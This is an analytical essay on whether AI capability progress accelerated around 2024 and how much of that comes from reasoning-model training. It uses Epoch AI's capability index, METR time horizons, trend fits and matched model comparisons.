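The real models were ahead of both steady lines. By mid-December the faster line had just reached 137, while o1 was at 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. o1-mini's interval runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so it may already have passed the second threshold in September. The record rose by 12.7 points between June and December, a rate of about 26 a year.

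A cluster is therefore evidence of fast progress around its date, and stronger evidence if we know how far apart the expert scores lie on the ECI scale. Ho and colleagues warn that without that knowledge, many tests saturating in quick succession can mislead, because tests of nearly equal difficulty would saturate close together at almost any pace of progress.

The cluster alone cannot show whether the fast progress was a jump or the start of a steeper trend. In the history with the jump, the pace never exceeds 6 points a year except at the jump itself, yet the three crossings still fall within about three months. With so few releases, and errors of several ECI points, it would be hard to tell this history from the steeper line. o1's lead over that line could be a jump, or the steeper trend could have started from a higher point. A fourth test at 145 would hardly help, since its crossing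 would come in July 2025 on the steeper line and in August 2025 after the jump. A test at 150 would help more, since its crossing would come in November 2025 on the steeper line and in June 2026 after the jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, but it uses years of scores from before and after that date.

The column for 6 points a year also understates how fast scores would have risen without reasoning models. In Epoch AI's data, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 134.3 in October 2024, and GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in February 2025. Non-reasoning models therefore passed the first threshold only one month after reasoning models did, and the second only two months after, though none had passed 141 by February. The highest score among non-reasoning models rose by about 11 points a year over those eight months. That figure is rough, and some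 of these models may have benefited indirectly from reasoning-model training.

### Where a single number fails

So far the example has assumed that every test measures the same ability, which is a decent approximation for many benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains on average about 81% of the variation between models.

Individual models can score far from the curve fitted above on Mock AIME. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking has an ECI of about 136 and scored 22%, compared with 38% on the curve. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, has a slightly lower ECI and scored 58%, compared with 33% on the curve. o1-mini also beat GPT-4.5 by 47% to 38% at nearly the same ECI. Reasoning models seem to do better at contest mathematics than their overall capability suggests. If so, they would pass an expert score in mathematics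 sooner than the worked example implies, without the same gain elsewhere.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions of skill with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of test scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first sum gives positive weight to all the tests and captures about half of the variation. The second is only borderline significant, and the rest look like noise. The second sum gives positive weight to tests of operating a computer or carrying out long tasks, and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that recent Claude models still do better at software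 engineering than their general ECI would predict, though their shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing.

Claudiness does not separate reasoning models from the others. The five least Claude-like models include the reasoning models GPT-5 and o4-mini, but also GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models. If the new training had mainly created a separate skill, one might expect a dimension with the reasoning models at one end, and the analysis found none. This is weak evidence for the one-number model, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores from similar models and kept only each model's best score across its reasoning settings. Either choice could hide such a dimension. Mock AIME also has one of the largest weights in the supposedly general first component, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning.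 An improvement in those skills alone would therefore raise a model's ECI and look like general progress.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates. A single underlying ability may improve everything at once, or developers may be working on many unrelated skills at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But one better training method would raise models above expert scores on every test of similar difficulty if there is a single ability, and only on tests of the skills it trains if the skills are unrelated.

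o1's uneven gains on GPQA Diamond fit the second explanation somewhat better. GPT-4o had nearly the same score in physics and biology, so the S-curve gives no obvious reason why o1 gained about 26 points more in physics. The test has few biology questions, which makes that figure rough, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with a uniform rise in ability.

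## Trend statistics: whether overall progress changed pace, and when

To see whether AI progress changed pace, researchers fit lines to several years of scores and test whether adding a bend or a jump improves the fit. They usually keep only the scores that beat those of every earlier model. On the ECI this leaves about twenty scores between early 2022 and mid-2026, most with an error of several points, so small changes in method can change the result.

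### Fits with a single bend

Ho and colleagues built an automatic detector for accelerations. It fits two straight lines that meet at the best-fitting bend date, and it flags an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first. On the real record scores, the bend came in spring 2024 and the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase is just short of the detector's threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so the slopes are equivalent to roughly 8 ECI points a year before the bend and 16 after it.

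Ho and colleagues also tested the detector on simulated scores, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. When the simulated pace of progress doubled for all models and noise was moderate, the detector usually found the change within two or three months. But when simulated progress was steady, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% with some combinations of noise and observation period. Even if the detector never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would therefore multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6 (1 divided by 0.38). The real data did not quite produce a positive result. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector as a prompt for further investigation.

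Epoch AI later did a similar analysis with scores up to December 2025. It covered 149 models released over four years, including 17 that set records. Epoch AI again fitted two lines that had to meet, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with scores rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters, so Epoch AI compared the two using standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. By one criterion, the scores were about six times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line did better on that criterion in about 80% of cases. The 90% intervals were wide, running from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

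There is therefore decent evidence that progress changed pace, but poor evidence of when. The two analyses agree closely, but they shouldn't count as separate confirmations because they use much the same benchmark scores and both fit a bent line. Epoch AI also did not compare the bent line with a smoothly accelerating curve.

Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast in hindsight. They extended the trend in record scores from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They deliberately chose an unfavourable date, right before the first reasoning models, so the small error seems to support smooth scaling. However, the size of the error depends heavily on the slope of the line. At their own slope for the period before the bend, scores would have risen about 0.40 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in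 August 2025, but the actual rise was 0.84. The forecast line must have been much steeper than that slope to fall only slightly short.

### Separate lines for reasoning models

In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested which of eight curves would have best predicted the performance of new models. The curves were a single straight line, a line that could bend, a pair of unconnected straight lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), and five smoothly accelerating curves, the most extreme of which reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, measured the error, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than fitting all the data at once, because a curve that follows the noise will predict badly.

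Epoch AI ran the comparison on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests writing machine-learning code for unusual problems. On the first three, the pair of lines did best overall, with reasoning models starting above the older trend and improving two to three times as fast. The finding held whether Epoch AI used record-setting models, the main numbered releases of the big developers, or daily values designed to stop frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

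Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so these data don't rule out a gradual speed-up with no break. The pair of lines had an advantage because Epoch AI decided which models counted as reasoning models after seeing how they performed. A forecaster in September 2024 would have had no reasoning models from which to estimate the second line.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, which suggests that progress there did not change pace. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, this result supports the idea that the new training caused the speed-up on the other three measures, because a general improvement should have shown up on WeirdML too. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could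 easily miss a change of pace and is weak evidence either way. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so there is also little basis for conclusions about other kinds of task.

The ECI trend lines of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models come from a later Epoch AI analysis of 13 reasoning and 10 non-reasoning models, with data up to 1 September 2026. On 12 September 2024, when o1-preview and o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points is the simplest estimate of the jump, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' pace.

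The estimated jump depends on which models define the older pace. Half of the ten non-reasoning models came out after o1-preview and scored well, which raises the trend line through all ten. A line through only the record scores set before o1-preview, starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, reaches about 130 in September 2024 and gives a jump of about 7 points. Individual scores are uncertain by a similar amount. For example, o1-mini's 90% interval is 5 points wide.

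There is also less evidence for a widening gap than the two slopes suggest. Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so the lines overlap for less than six months. Over that period the fitted gap grew from 4.7 to 8.3 points, but the lead of the best reasoning model over the best non-reasoning one shrank from 6.6 to 5.0. After February 2025, the gap widens only because the non-reasoning line is extrapolated. The data do show that record scores kept rising at about 14 points a year.

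### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is a partly separate check. METR estimates it from its own set of tasks, mostly in software, but Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's horizon fairly well from its general capability score, which accounted for about 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85).

These are the successive records from GPT-4 onwards in the METR data that Epoch AI used:

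| Released | Model | Time horizon (minutes) | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 5.4 | No |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 8.6 | No |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.7 | No |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 22.2 | Yes |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 29.6 | No |
| December 2024 | o1 | 39.2 | Yes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.1 | Yes |
| April 2025 | o3 | 91.3 | Yes |
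| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 110.1 | Yes |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 113.7 | Yes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 137.3 | Yes |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 161.8 | Yes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 288.9 | Yes |

The record horizon doubled about every eight and a half months from GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about every four and a half months from then to Claude Opus 4.5. So the horizon also grew faster after mid-2024, but it shows little sign of a jump at o1-preview. That model's horizon was only 19% longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, a difference well within the error of either estimate, and an updated Claude without reasoning training overtook it a month later. The ECI record, by contrast, rose 6.6 points in a single day.

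Estimates of the speed-up depend on which earlier period is used for comparison. Epoch AI's bent line gave a 40% speed-up starting in October 2024. METR's original paper, as Ho and colleagues report it, found that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four during 2024, a 75% speed-up. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, compares growth of about tenfold a year with about threefold before 2024, which is slightly more than double the pace on a logarithmic scale. In the same METR data, the horizon doubled roughly every six months from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of about 0.04 minutes, to GPT-4. Progress then slowed for a while, and comparing the later pace with that slow period makes it look more exceptional.

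The measure has also changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the models with a revised set of tasks and new evaluation software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, mostly because existing models were re-estimated. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. A revision of this size matters because the disputed speed-up may be as small as 40%.

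The horizon kept growing until at least April 2026, but the series can't show whether the pace changed in 2026. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, puts the frontier at about 17 hours in April 2026 and the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

### Why the bend comes before o1-preview

The timing of the speed-up is some evidence against reasoning models as its cause. Both bent-line fits of the ECI place it in March or April 2024, about five months before anyone could use a reasoning model. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date ends on 19 August, three and a half weeks before o1-preview was released.

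The shape of the fitted line can explain most of this. Both analyses required the two pieces to meet. If capability in fact jumped by $J$ at a date $t_0$ and then grew faster than before by $c$ points a year, the new line lies above the old one at $t_0$. Extended backwards, it meets the old line only at

$$t^* = t_0 - \frac{J}{c}$$

On Epoch AI's two lines, $J$ is 4.7 points and $c$ is 7.8 points a year, so the lines meet 0.6 years before 12 September 2024, in early February. A continuous line can't jump, so it has to steepen early to be high enough by the autumn.

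The effect can be tested on artificial data that assume Epoch AI's two lines were exactly right, with scores following the older line until 12 September 2024 and jumping to the newer one that day. The test uses the lines' exact values at the release dates of 19 record-setting models, which are GPT-3.5 and the 18 from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The best continuous two-piece line through these values bends on about 11 April 2024 and overstates the later pace, at 15.1 points a year instead of 14.2. Epoch AI's fit to the real scores had its bend on 8 April and a later pace of 15.5. The match to within days is partly luck, since the two sets of models differ, but this method should give a bend in April if the change came in September.

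The real scores of the same 19 models put the bend in late March. That date depends heavily on GPT-3.5. Without it, the series starts with GPT-4, which no model beat for nearly a year, so a bend at any date between March 2023 and February 2024 fits equally well.

A probable dating error also made the bend in Epoch AI's earlier analysis come out too early. That analysis's 17 records include Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 with a score of 132.3. The September 2026 table lists two versions of that model, one from May that scores 127.2 and one from late September that scores 132.7, so the earlier analysis seems to have given the May version the September version's score. Replacing Gemini 1.5 Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the mid-2024 record moves the best-fitting bend about five weeks later, to mid-May.

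### Whether progress sped up before reasoning models

Progress may still have sped up in early 2024. The ECI record rose only from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. It then reached 130.0 by 20 June, a pace of more than 11 points a year, which is close to the pace of the reasoning models. METR's horizon more than doubled between November 2023 and June 2024. None of the models behind these gains was a reasoning model, and non-reasoning models kept improving quickly into early 2025.

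The quick gains of spring 2024 may have been the end of a lull rather than the start of a new pace. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it came out, and they took a year to catch up. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ECI record rose by only about 3 points a year, slower than any estimate of the older trend. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score was near the bottom of that range, there was no lull and no acceleration in the spring.

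But the lull can't fully explain the fast improvement of non-reasoning models, which continued after they had caught up. Developers may have found better data or other improvements in 2024, or they may have used some reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they released anything as a reasoning model. The trend data cannot separate these possibilities. A modest acceleration before September 2024 seems likely, with a larger change when reasoning models arrived. The evidence for the larger change is stronger, because the jump of 5 to 7 points on the ECI falls on a known date, while the earlier acceleration rests on four scores within four months.

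### The trend through 2026

*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the faster trend will be temporary and that progress will likely return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

The ECI showed no such slowdown by the middle of 2026. The record rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Of the 13 records set by reasoning models in Epoch AI's table, the seven up to October 2025 rise at about 13 points a year and the six after it at about 17. The difference between the two groups is uncertain with so few models, but the pace clearly didn't fall back to 6 or 8 points a year.

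Progress slowed in the summer of 2026. By 1 September the trend line had reached about 165, but Claude Fable 5 still held the record in Epoch AI's data, with a score near the bottom of the 90% prediction interval. Progress in the autumn more than made up for this. Epoch AI's line, extended to mid-November 2026, gives 168, with an interval from 164 to 174. Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's index, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 that month, at the top of the interval. The comparison is rough because Globaia's chart also has GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126, so the scale has probably shifted between editions. Still, the trend that began with o1 had at least held over those 26 months.

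There may have been a second acceleration around October 2025, which complicates the interpretation of the first. According to Globaia, METR reported on 5 November 2026 on a study of Anthropic's internal data. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a 1.9-fold increase (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the increase fell to 1.4-fold, about what the split in Epoch AI's table suggests. METR guesses that by October 2026 about 80% of the speed-up came from AI systems helping with research, but that other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

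If METR is right, part of the pace of progress in 2026 has little to do with how quickly reasoning-model training was improving. The gains from that training could already have begun to shrink while help from AI made up the difference. Continued fast progress is therefore weaker evidence that the 2024 method had a lasting effect than it would have been a year earlier.

### How well each explanation fits

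Each explanation corresponds to a different shape of line, so we can compare them by how closely each line fits the same scores. The table uses the 19 record-setting models from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5. In the lines that include a jump, it falls on 12 September 2024.

| Shape of the line | Explanation | Typical miss (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | Smooth scaling | 4.0 |
| Jump, then the same slope as before | One-time jump | 3.3 |
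| Bend without a jump, at the best date | Faster trend | 1.4 |
| Jump, then a new slope | Faster trend with a jump | 1.1 |

The first two shapes fit poorly. A straight line is too steep before 2024 and too low in 2026. Adding a jump helps only a little, because the records kept rising much faster than before for 21 months after it. This result doesn't depend on GPT-4's unusual score, since the older slope stays below 5 points a year without it. Smooth scaling could still be right only if it means a gradual acceleration that began before the new training and owes little to it. Some of Epoch AI's smooth curves would be consistent with that.

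Both versions of a faster trend fit well. The version with a jump fits slightly better and has no more free parameters, provided the date of o1-preview is taken as given. But its 0.3-point advantage is small compared with the errors in the scores, and there is hardly any jump in METR's data, so the evidence for a jump is moderate. The evidence for a faster pace is considerably stronger. The faster pace appears on three of Epoch AI's four measures, and most estimates put it at 1.4 to 2.5 times the old one.

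The statistics point slightly more towards a lasting speed-up than a temporary one. Two years of fast progress rule out a speed-up of only a few months, but not one that lasts three or four years. The help that AI now gives to AI research could also hide the end of such a speed-up.

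## Model comparisons: reasoning models against models without the training

Comparing individual models gives better evidence about the cause of the speed-up than trend lines do. If two models share the same pretraining and only one had reasoning-model training, the difference between their scores comes from the stages after pretraining. If models released soon afterward reached the same scores without reasoning-model training, the training brought expert-level scores forward by only a few months.

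### How much pretraining the method was worth

The compute-equivalent gain of roughly 10 comes from *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI. They fitted an S-curve that predicts test scores from training compute, using data from one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the training compute of the model without reasoning training.

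With a plain logistic curve, the calculation fits on one line. Write $F$ for pretraining compute and suppose that a model's score is $\sigma(a + k \log_{10} F)$. If the score is $s_0$ without the training and $s_1$ with it, then

$$\text{gain} = 10^{\,(\operatorname{logit} s_1 - \operatorname{logit} s_0)/k}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} s = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Ho and Berg found a gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond for o1 over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. OpenAI's scores of 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1 have logits of 0.02 and 1.23, so a gain of 9 corresponds to $k \approx 1.26$. On that curve, ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to about 78%. Because $k$ sits in an exponent, a small error in the curve changes the estimated gain a lot. If the true curve were half as steep, the same two scores would give a gain of 81.

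The estimates therefore vary widely, from 1 to 100 with a central value of around 10, across several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models and three tests of mathematics and science. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, so almost none of the gain came from training for longer.

Training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the central value is equivalent to twenty months of compute growth, the low end of the range to none, and the high end to about forty months.

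The estimate has several weaknesses, which don't all bias it in the same direction. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so the gain includes the effects of both training and extra computation at test time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and turning on extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

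Epoch AI's curve also ignores other improvements in method, which probably makes the gain look too small. Later GPT models had better training techniques as well as more compute, and the curve attributes the effects of both to compute. Correcting for this would make the curve flatter and the gain larger. The conversion to twenty months would change less, because developers would also have used better techniques to close the larger gap.

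The choice of pairs is partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and the Anthropic estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Most other developers had released too few models with known compute to fit a curve. At the top of the range, the comparison is also purely hypothetical, because there isn't enough text to pretrain a leading model on a hundred times more of it in the usual way. I would not rely on the figure of 10, but a severalfold gain for little extra compute is hard to explain away.

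### Other matched pairs

The ECI allows the same comparison for developers whose compute is unknown. These pairs come from Epoch AI's September 2026 table:

| Without the training | ECI | With the training | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 135.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
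| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 | 5.5 |

The Qwen3 models come from Alibaba and Kimi K2 from Moonshot, both Chinese companies. Four of the five gaps are between 5.5 and 6.7 points, close to the 5-to-7-point jump estimated from the trend lines for September 2024. A gap of that size is about a year of progress at the pace of the non-reasoning line. o1's lead over GPT-4o is twice as large, presumably because OpenAI had more time to develop the method after o1-preview.

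If reasoning-model training made scores keep rising faster, these gaps should widen over time, and they don't. But the later models in the left-hand column probably gained something from this training too, which would hide any widening. Each score also has an error of a few points.

### Where the gains were largest

The pattern of o1's gains suggests, though not perfectly, that the training caused them rather than o1 being a better model overall. Gains from the training should be largest on tasks where a program can check the answers, while a better model overall should have improved on most kinds of task.

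Math scores rose far more than science scores in every pair of models with results for both. From DeepSeek-V3 to R1, the AIME score rose from 39.2% to 79.8%, while the GPQA Diamond score rose only from 59.1% to 71.5%, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares Alibaba models of the same size that either answer directly or reason first. In the models with 8 billion weights, reasoning raised the 2025 AIME score from 45.9% to 80.3%, but the GPQA score only from 61.9% to 69.9%. Both scores started near the middle of the scale, where a test's S-curve is steep, so the starting position on the curve doesn't fully explain the difference. Within GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was also much larger in physics than in biology.

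However, the gains extended well beyond mathematics. OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models across Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks. Only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others showed gains of more than five percentage points.

Reasoning models barely improved on the others on GeoBench, which asks where in the world a photo was taken, and on a test of creative fiction. Creative fiction seems hard to mark automatically, but a program can mark GeoBench by measuring the distance between a guess and the true location. Ho and Berg suggest that GeoBench depends more on how well a model handles images, and that developers had put less effort into it than into mathematics. They also point to exceptions. Reasoning models do notably better on VPCT,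 which also uses images, and several beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers. Ease of checking is therefore only a rough guide to which scores will rise.

GPT-4.5 makes a useful contrast, because OpenAI improved it in a different way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) attributes its gains over GPT-4o to "purely scaling up unsupervised learning", which means more pretraining. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.1, a further non-reasoning model, in April 2025 lists all four models side by side:

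| Test | GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.1% | 36.7% | 48.1% | 74.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.0% | 69.5% | 66.3% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | 85.7% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| MMMU | 68.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 33.2% | 38.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling other programs) | 66.5% | 63.0% | 65.5% | 47.6% |
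| OpenAI-MRCR (finding items in long texts) | 31.9% | 38.5% | 57.2% | 22.1% |

GPT-4.5 closed between 73% and 84% of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 on GPQA Diamond, MMLU and MMMU, but only 39% of it on AIME. The GPQA figure is slightly too high. OpenAI notes that GPT-4o's GPQA score rises from about 46% to 54% if a model, instead of a simple text-matching rule, extracts its final answers. With that correction, GPT-4.5 still closes 71% of the gap.

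On the last two tests in the table, o1 did worse than GPT-4o. A general advance is unlikely to have caused that, but training focused on solving hard problems could have. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5%, o1 47% and GPT-4o 38.2%. The small reasoning model o3-mini scored only 15%, although it got 87.3% on AIME. So the new training seems to have improved problem solving much more than factual knowledge, while more pretraining did closer to the opposite.

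### When other models caught up

A score that a non-reasoning model reached a few months later would probably have arrived without the new training. These are the earliest matches among the main non-reasoning models, with delays counted from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI published the scores of both o1-preview and o1:

| Score to match | Non-reasoning model | Released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
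| MMLU, expert estimate of 89.8% | GPT-4.5, 90.8% | February 2025 | 5½ months |
| GPQA Diamond, experts' score of just under 70% | GPT-4.5, 71.4% | February 2025 | 5½ months |
| GPQA Diamond, o1-preview's 73.3% | Claude Opus 4 without thinking, 74.9% | May 2025 | 8 months |
| MMMU, o1's 78.2% | None by April 2025 (GPT-4.5, 75.2%) | – | Over 7 months |
| Codeforces, median competitor | DeepSeek-V3, 52nd percentile | December 2024 | 3½ months |
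| AIME 2024, o1-preview's 44.6% | Updated DeepSeek-V3, 59.4% | March 2025 | 6 months |
| AIME 2024, o1's 74.4% | Qwen3-30B Instruct, 72.9% (just short) | July 2025 | About 10 months |

The delay on GPQA Diamond was short. Its exact date is uncertain because GPT-4.5 scored close to the experts, and OpenAI's later table lowers that score from 71.4% to 69.5%. GPT-4.1 fell just short in April, with 67%, give or take three points, on Epoch AI's own test, quoted in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), in which every model ran without thinking, lists Claude Opus 4 at 74.9% and Kimi K2 at 75.1%. By the summer of 2025, non-reasoning models were therefore clearly past 70% and roughly level with o1, which scores 75.7% in OpenAI's later table.

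The delay for MMLU is at most five and a half months, because Google had already claimed 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in 2023, using many samples per question. The Codeforces delay is less reliable. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) places GPT-4o at the 24th percentile, while OpenAI placed it at the 11th, so the two companies must have run the test differently. DeepSeek-V3 also scored far below o1's 89th percentile. The o3 preview's result on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't suit this comparison because it also depended on training puzzles and a thousand attempts.

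The delay on AIME is longer, but at first it does not look very long. *Kimi K2 Base*, the model's download page, reports 69.6% for Kimi K2 in July 2025, and *AgentMath* (2025) lists 72.9% for the non-thinking version of a small Qwen3 model from the same month. Both scores are slightly below o1's, but the difference is well within the test's noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that repeated runs of a single model scored anywhere from 60% to 80%.

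These later scores may also overstate the non-reasoning models' ability. The 2024 problems were public before developers collected the training data for many of these models. GPT-4.1's data, for instance, runs to June 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* documentation. On the 2025 contest, Kimi K2's score fell to 49.5%, and the scores of the six other models in its comparison fell by 9 to 16 points. The 2025 problems may have been harder, since reasoning models tended to lose points as well. But if some models had been trained on the 2024 problems, the ten-month estimate is too short.

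### The rise of non-reasoning models in 2024

The best evidence against giving reasoning-model training most of the credit is that other models were improving nearly as fast. After the lull that followed GPT-4, the highest ECI score among non-reasoning models rose by 11 points in the twelve months from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, while reasoning models improved by 14 points a year.

At that pace, models without reasoning training would have reached the same scores only a little later. A version of Gemini 2.0 Flash matched o1-preview's score of 135.8 in early February 2025, less than five months after o1-preview came out. GPT-4.5 passed o1-mini's 136.6 three weeks later. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, also points out that several models that don't write long chains of thought lie on the faster trend.

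There are two arguments for crediting some of this progress to the new method. The first is that developers were already using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in models they didn't present as reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the model most often suspected of this. In DeepSeek's tests, its October 2024 version solved 50.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, against GPT-4o's 38.8%, and scored 45.3% on a test of editing code in several languages, against 16.0%. But it scored only 16.0% on AIME and did slightly worse than GPT-4o on Codeforces. Reinforcement learning on everyday software tasks, with test cases to check the results, would produce this pattern of scores.

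Better training data about software would do the same, however. Epoch AI mentions that leading developers were focusing more on reinforcement learning around that time, but doesn't tie this to the model. The reply is plausible but unproven. If it's right, some of the 2024 rise came from rewarding correct results, and less of it came from the long chains of thought that made o1 look new.

The other reply is that non-reasoning models learned from the output of reasoning models. Release dates limit how much this can explain. By 24 September 2024, an updated Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached 132.7, completing more than half of the year's 11-point rise. OpenAI had released o1-preview only twelve days before, too late for Google to have trained on its answers. OpenAI also showed users only summaries of the model's chains of thought, so rivals could not copy the reasoning directly. The reply is much stronger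 for models released in 2025 and for developers with a reasoning model of their own.

### Models on both sides of the line

DeepSeek-V3 shows how a model could count as non-reasoning and still get much of the reasoning training. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on 1.5 million examples. For the examples in mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles, it started with answers from an internal version of R1, which were accurate but long and badly formatted. It then trained a specialist model for each field, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to combine R1's checking and reflection with a shorter style. These models generated many answers, and DeepSeek kept the good ones as examples for V3.

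V3 afterwards had its own reinforcement learning, which used the same group comparison that DeepSeek later used for R1-Zero and had programs check the answers to some mathematics and coding problems. V3 had therefore received some reasoning-model training, as defined here, but it lacked the long chain of thought.

DeepSeek measured part of the effect by training an older model, V2.5, with and without the R1 examples:

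| Test | Without R1 examples | With R1 examples | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 74.6% | 83.2% | 769 → 1,510 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 31.1% | 37.4% | 718 → 783 tokens |

Answers on the programming test hardly got longer, so at least part of the improvement came from something other than more computation per answer. DeepSeek credits V3's strong mathematics scores to these examples, so V3 is a poor guide to how models would have scored if reasoning models didn't exist.

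In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the two categories share the same weights. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Alibaba fine-tuned the largest models on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. Users choose the mode with a setting. In non-thinking mode, the software inserts an empty reasoning section before the model starts, so the model goes straight to its answer. The smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls strong-to-weak distillation. When such a model does well with thinking switched off, nobody can tell how much of its performance comes from training for the other mode. Alibaba released separate versions in July 2025, but they belong to the same family, so the one that nearly matched o1 on AIME is hardly an independent test.

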